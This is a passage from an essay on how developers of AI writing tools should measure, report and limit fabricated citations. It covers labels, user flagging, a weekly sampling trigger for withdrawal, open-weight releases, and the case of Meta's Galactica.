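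The other danger is that readers may take a green tick beside a reference to mean that someone has checked the claim as well. The European Commission's guidelines warn that a model may summarise a paper wrongly even when the citation is correct. "Record found" is therefore a better label than "verified", and the tool should show the supporting passage next to the claim whenever it has one.

Lookups add a little delay and some cost for database access. A tool that takes 20 seconds to write an answer can run the lookups during that time.

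### Reports, corrections and a rule for stopping

Some failures will appear only after launch. Thomas and Hair include continued monitoring among their four main recommendations for development teams. Solaiman describes two ways to involve the public: a system for flagging bad output, and bounties paid to people who find faults. A button beside each reference would be enough for flagging. Galactica's demo had no similar feature, as one critic complained at the time.

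The evidence for these practices comes mainly from individual cases. OpenAI withdrew three faulty mathematics manuscripts, which shows that a developer can correct its output quickly when it still controls the files. Flemyng and Lenkewitz count an unresponsive developer as a reason to consider rejecting a tool, so being responsive may also benefit developers commercially.

User reports are a poor way to estimate a fabrication rate, because most users don't check citations and those who do may not report the fabricated ones. The developer should use reports to find new kinds of failure and regular sampling to estimate the rate.

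A company that stores conversations could also notify everyone who received a reference that later proved false. The notice might reach an author before submission, but the company would have to keep and search people's unpublished work. RAISE recommends that developers not make users share their data for future development, so the notifications should be optional.

The recommendation to state in advance what would trigger withdrawal has the least support from experience. Thomas and Hair give no error level at which a developer should withdraw a tool, and their field has not agreed on one for adopting a tool either. The argument for a trigger is practical, because during a controversy managers have to decide quickly, critics suspect them of hiding something, and the public may never learn the reason for the decision. Meta's vague explanations for closing the Galactica demo left people unsure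 why it had closed.

In one simple, workable trigger, a developer checks 1,000 new references each week and switches the reference feature off if five or more are fabricated. If the true fabrication rate is 0.1%, the developer would expect to find one a week, and would find five or more by chance only about once in five years. If an update raised the rate to 1%, the check would have a 97% chance of detecting the problem in the first week. The developer would then repair the feature, repeat the launch test and publish the result.

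Such a rule punishes a company for measuring its tool, since a rival that never samples its references can't trigger it. That is a good reason to keep the penalty small. A company loses much less by switching off references than by closing the whole service, so it is more likely to promise to do so.

### What changes when the weights are public

Most of the practices described so far assume that the developer runs the model. If people can download it, the developer can't control the temperature, require a lookup or switch anything off. Solaiman points out that users of downloaded models can easily remove safeguards such as content filters, and that licences are hard to enforce when nobody can monitor use.

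Developers therefore have to rely more on testing before release. Testing one set of settings is not enough, because users will choose their own. A developer could test four temperatures, each with and without search, using 3,000 references in each of the eight conditions, or 24,000 in total. It can then recommend the best settings in the model card and use them in every sample command.

The developer can also supply the lookup program with the model and switch it on by default. People who want to remove it will, but many who build small tools for their laboratory will probably leave it on. Those who turn the model into a public product take on the duties of a developer, including testing it again, because further training or a different search tool can change the rate of fabricated citations.

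Open weights also have advantages. Solaiman and colleagues note that someone who runs a model locally can keep the same version for as long as they like. A fabrication rate measured at release therefore stays valid for an unmodified copy run with the same settings, whereas the owner of a hosted model can replace it at any time. Outsiders can also repeat the developer's test or test fields that it left out.

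A sensible compromise is to host the model first and release the weights after the tests and the trial with scientists. The developer would lose some of the early benefits of openness but would find the worst faults while it could still correct them.

### The case for releasing early

Some researchers think all this testing would delay public use, which they consider the best test. Galactica's team reasoned this way, and Solaiman cites the model's demo as an example of how large-scale probing can reveal flaws. Small trials produce far fewer unusual requests than public use does.

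That argument is strong for failures that nobody has thought of, but much weaker for invented references, which Galactica's team already knew about from its own tests. The team could have measured how often the model invented references by looking up a few thousand of them. Three days of public ridicule did not provide that rate. Taylor told Lambert that the team probably took more risk than it should have. Pineau similarly told VentureBeat that if she were doing it today, "we would just manage the release".

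Delay also hurts a small company more than a large one. Ng thought it fair to hold big companies to a higher standard because they can use their resources to win many users quickly. The number of likely users is a better basis for the standard than company size, since a two-person start-up with a popular chatbot can spread as many false references as Meta. A laboratory that shares a tool with 30 colleagues could reasonably settle for 300 test references and a clear warning.

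Critics of restricted access point out that models released this way have leaked, as Stable Diffusion and Llama did. These leaks are a reason to keep a trial on the developer's servers, where a tester can share a password or a screenshot but cannot copy the model. Solaiman thinks restricting access creates a useful barrier even when testers download the model.

Warnings have not been enough to prevent fabricated references, though other critics of new duties for developers consider them sufficient. Galactica and ChatGPT both launched with warnings, yet fabricated references in published papers still rose steeply. Warnings are honest and easy to add, and they may have helped, since authors might have submitted even more false references without them.

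The remaining dispute is about responsibility. Flemyng and colleagues and the European Commission both hold scientists ultimately responsible for what they publish, which is reasonable because scientists choose their sources. The Commission suggests that researchers could favour tools that provide citations, but still holds them responsible for the result.

Solaiman cites a survey in which language technology researchers split about evenly on whether developers are responsible when people misuse a system after release. The case for holding developers responsible for fabricated citations is stronger, because an author who asks a writing tool for references is using it as its developer intended.

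Fabricated citations also harm people other than the user. A reviewer spends time searching for a paper that doesn't exist, a reader may trust the claim it is cited for, and a researcher may find their name on work they never wrote. None of them chose the tool or saw its warning. Leaving the checking to users also wastes effort. Looking up 50 references by hand takes just over four hours at five minutes each, and every author has to do it again for the next paper. The developer can write one program that does most of this work for all of them.

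Developers still have their own duties when authors are held responsible. Flemyng and colleagues ask scientists to justify their choice of AI tool with evidence that it is sound, and recognise that scientists can do this only if developers publish their tests and the tool's limits. An author can fairly be held responsible for using a tool with a known fabrication rate of 1%, but cannot weigh the risk if the developer never measured the rate.
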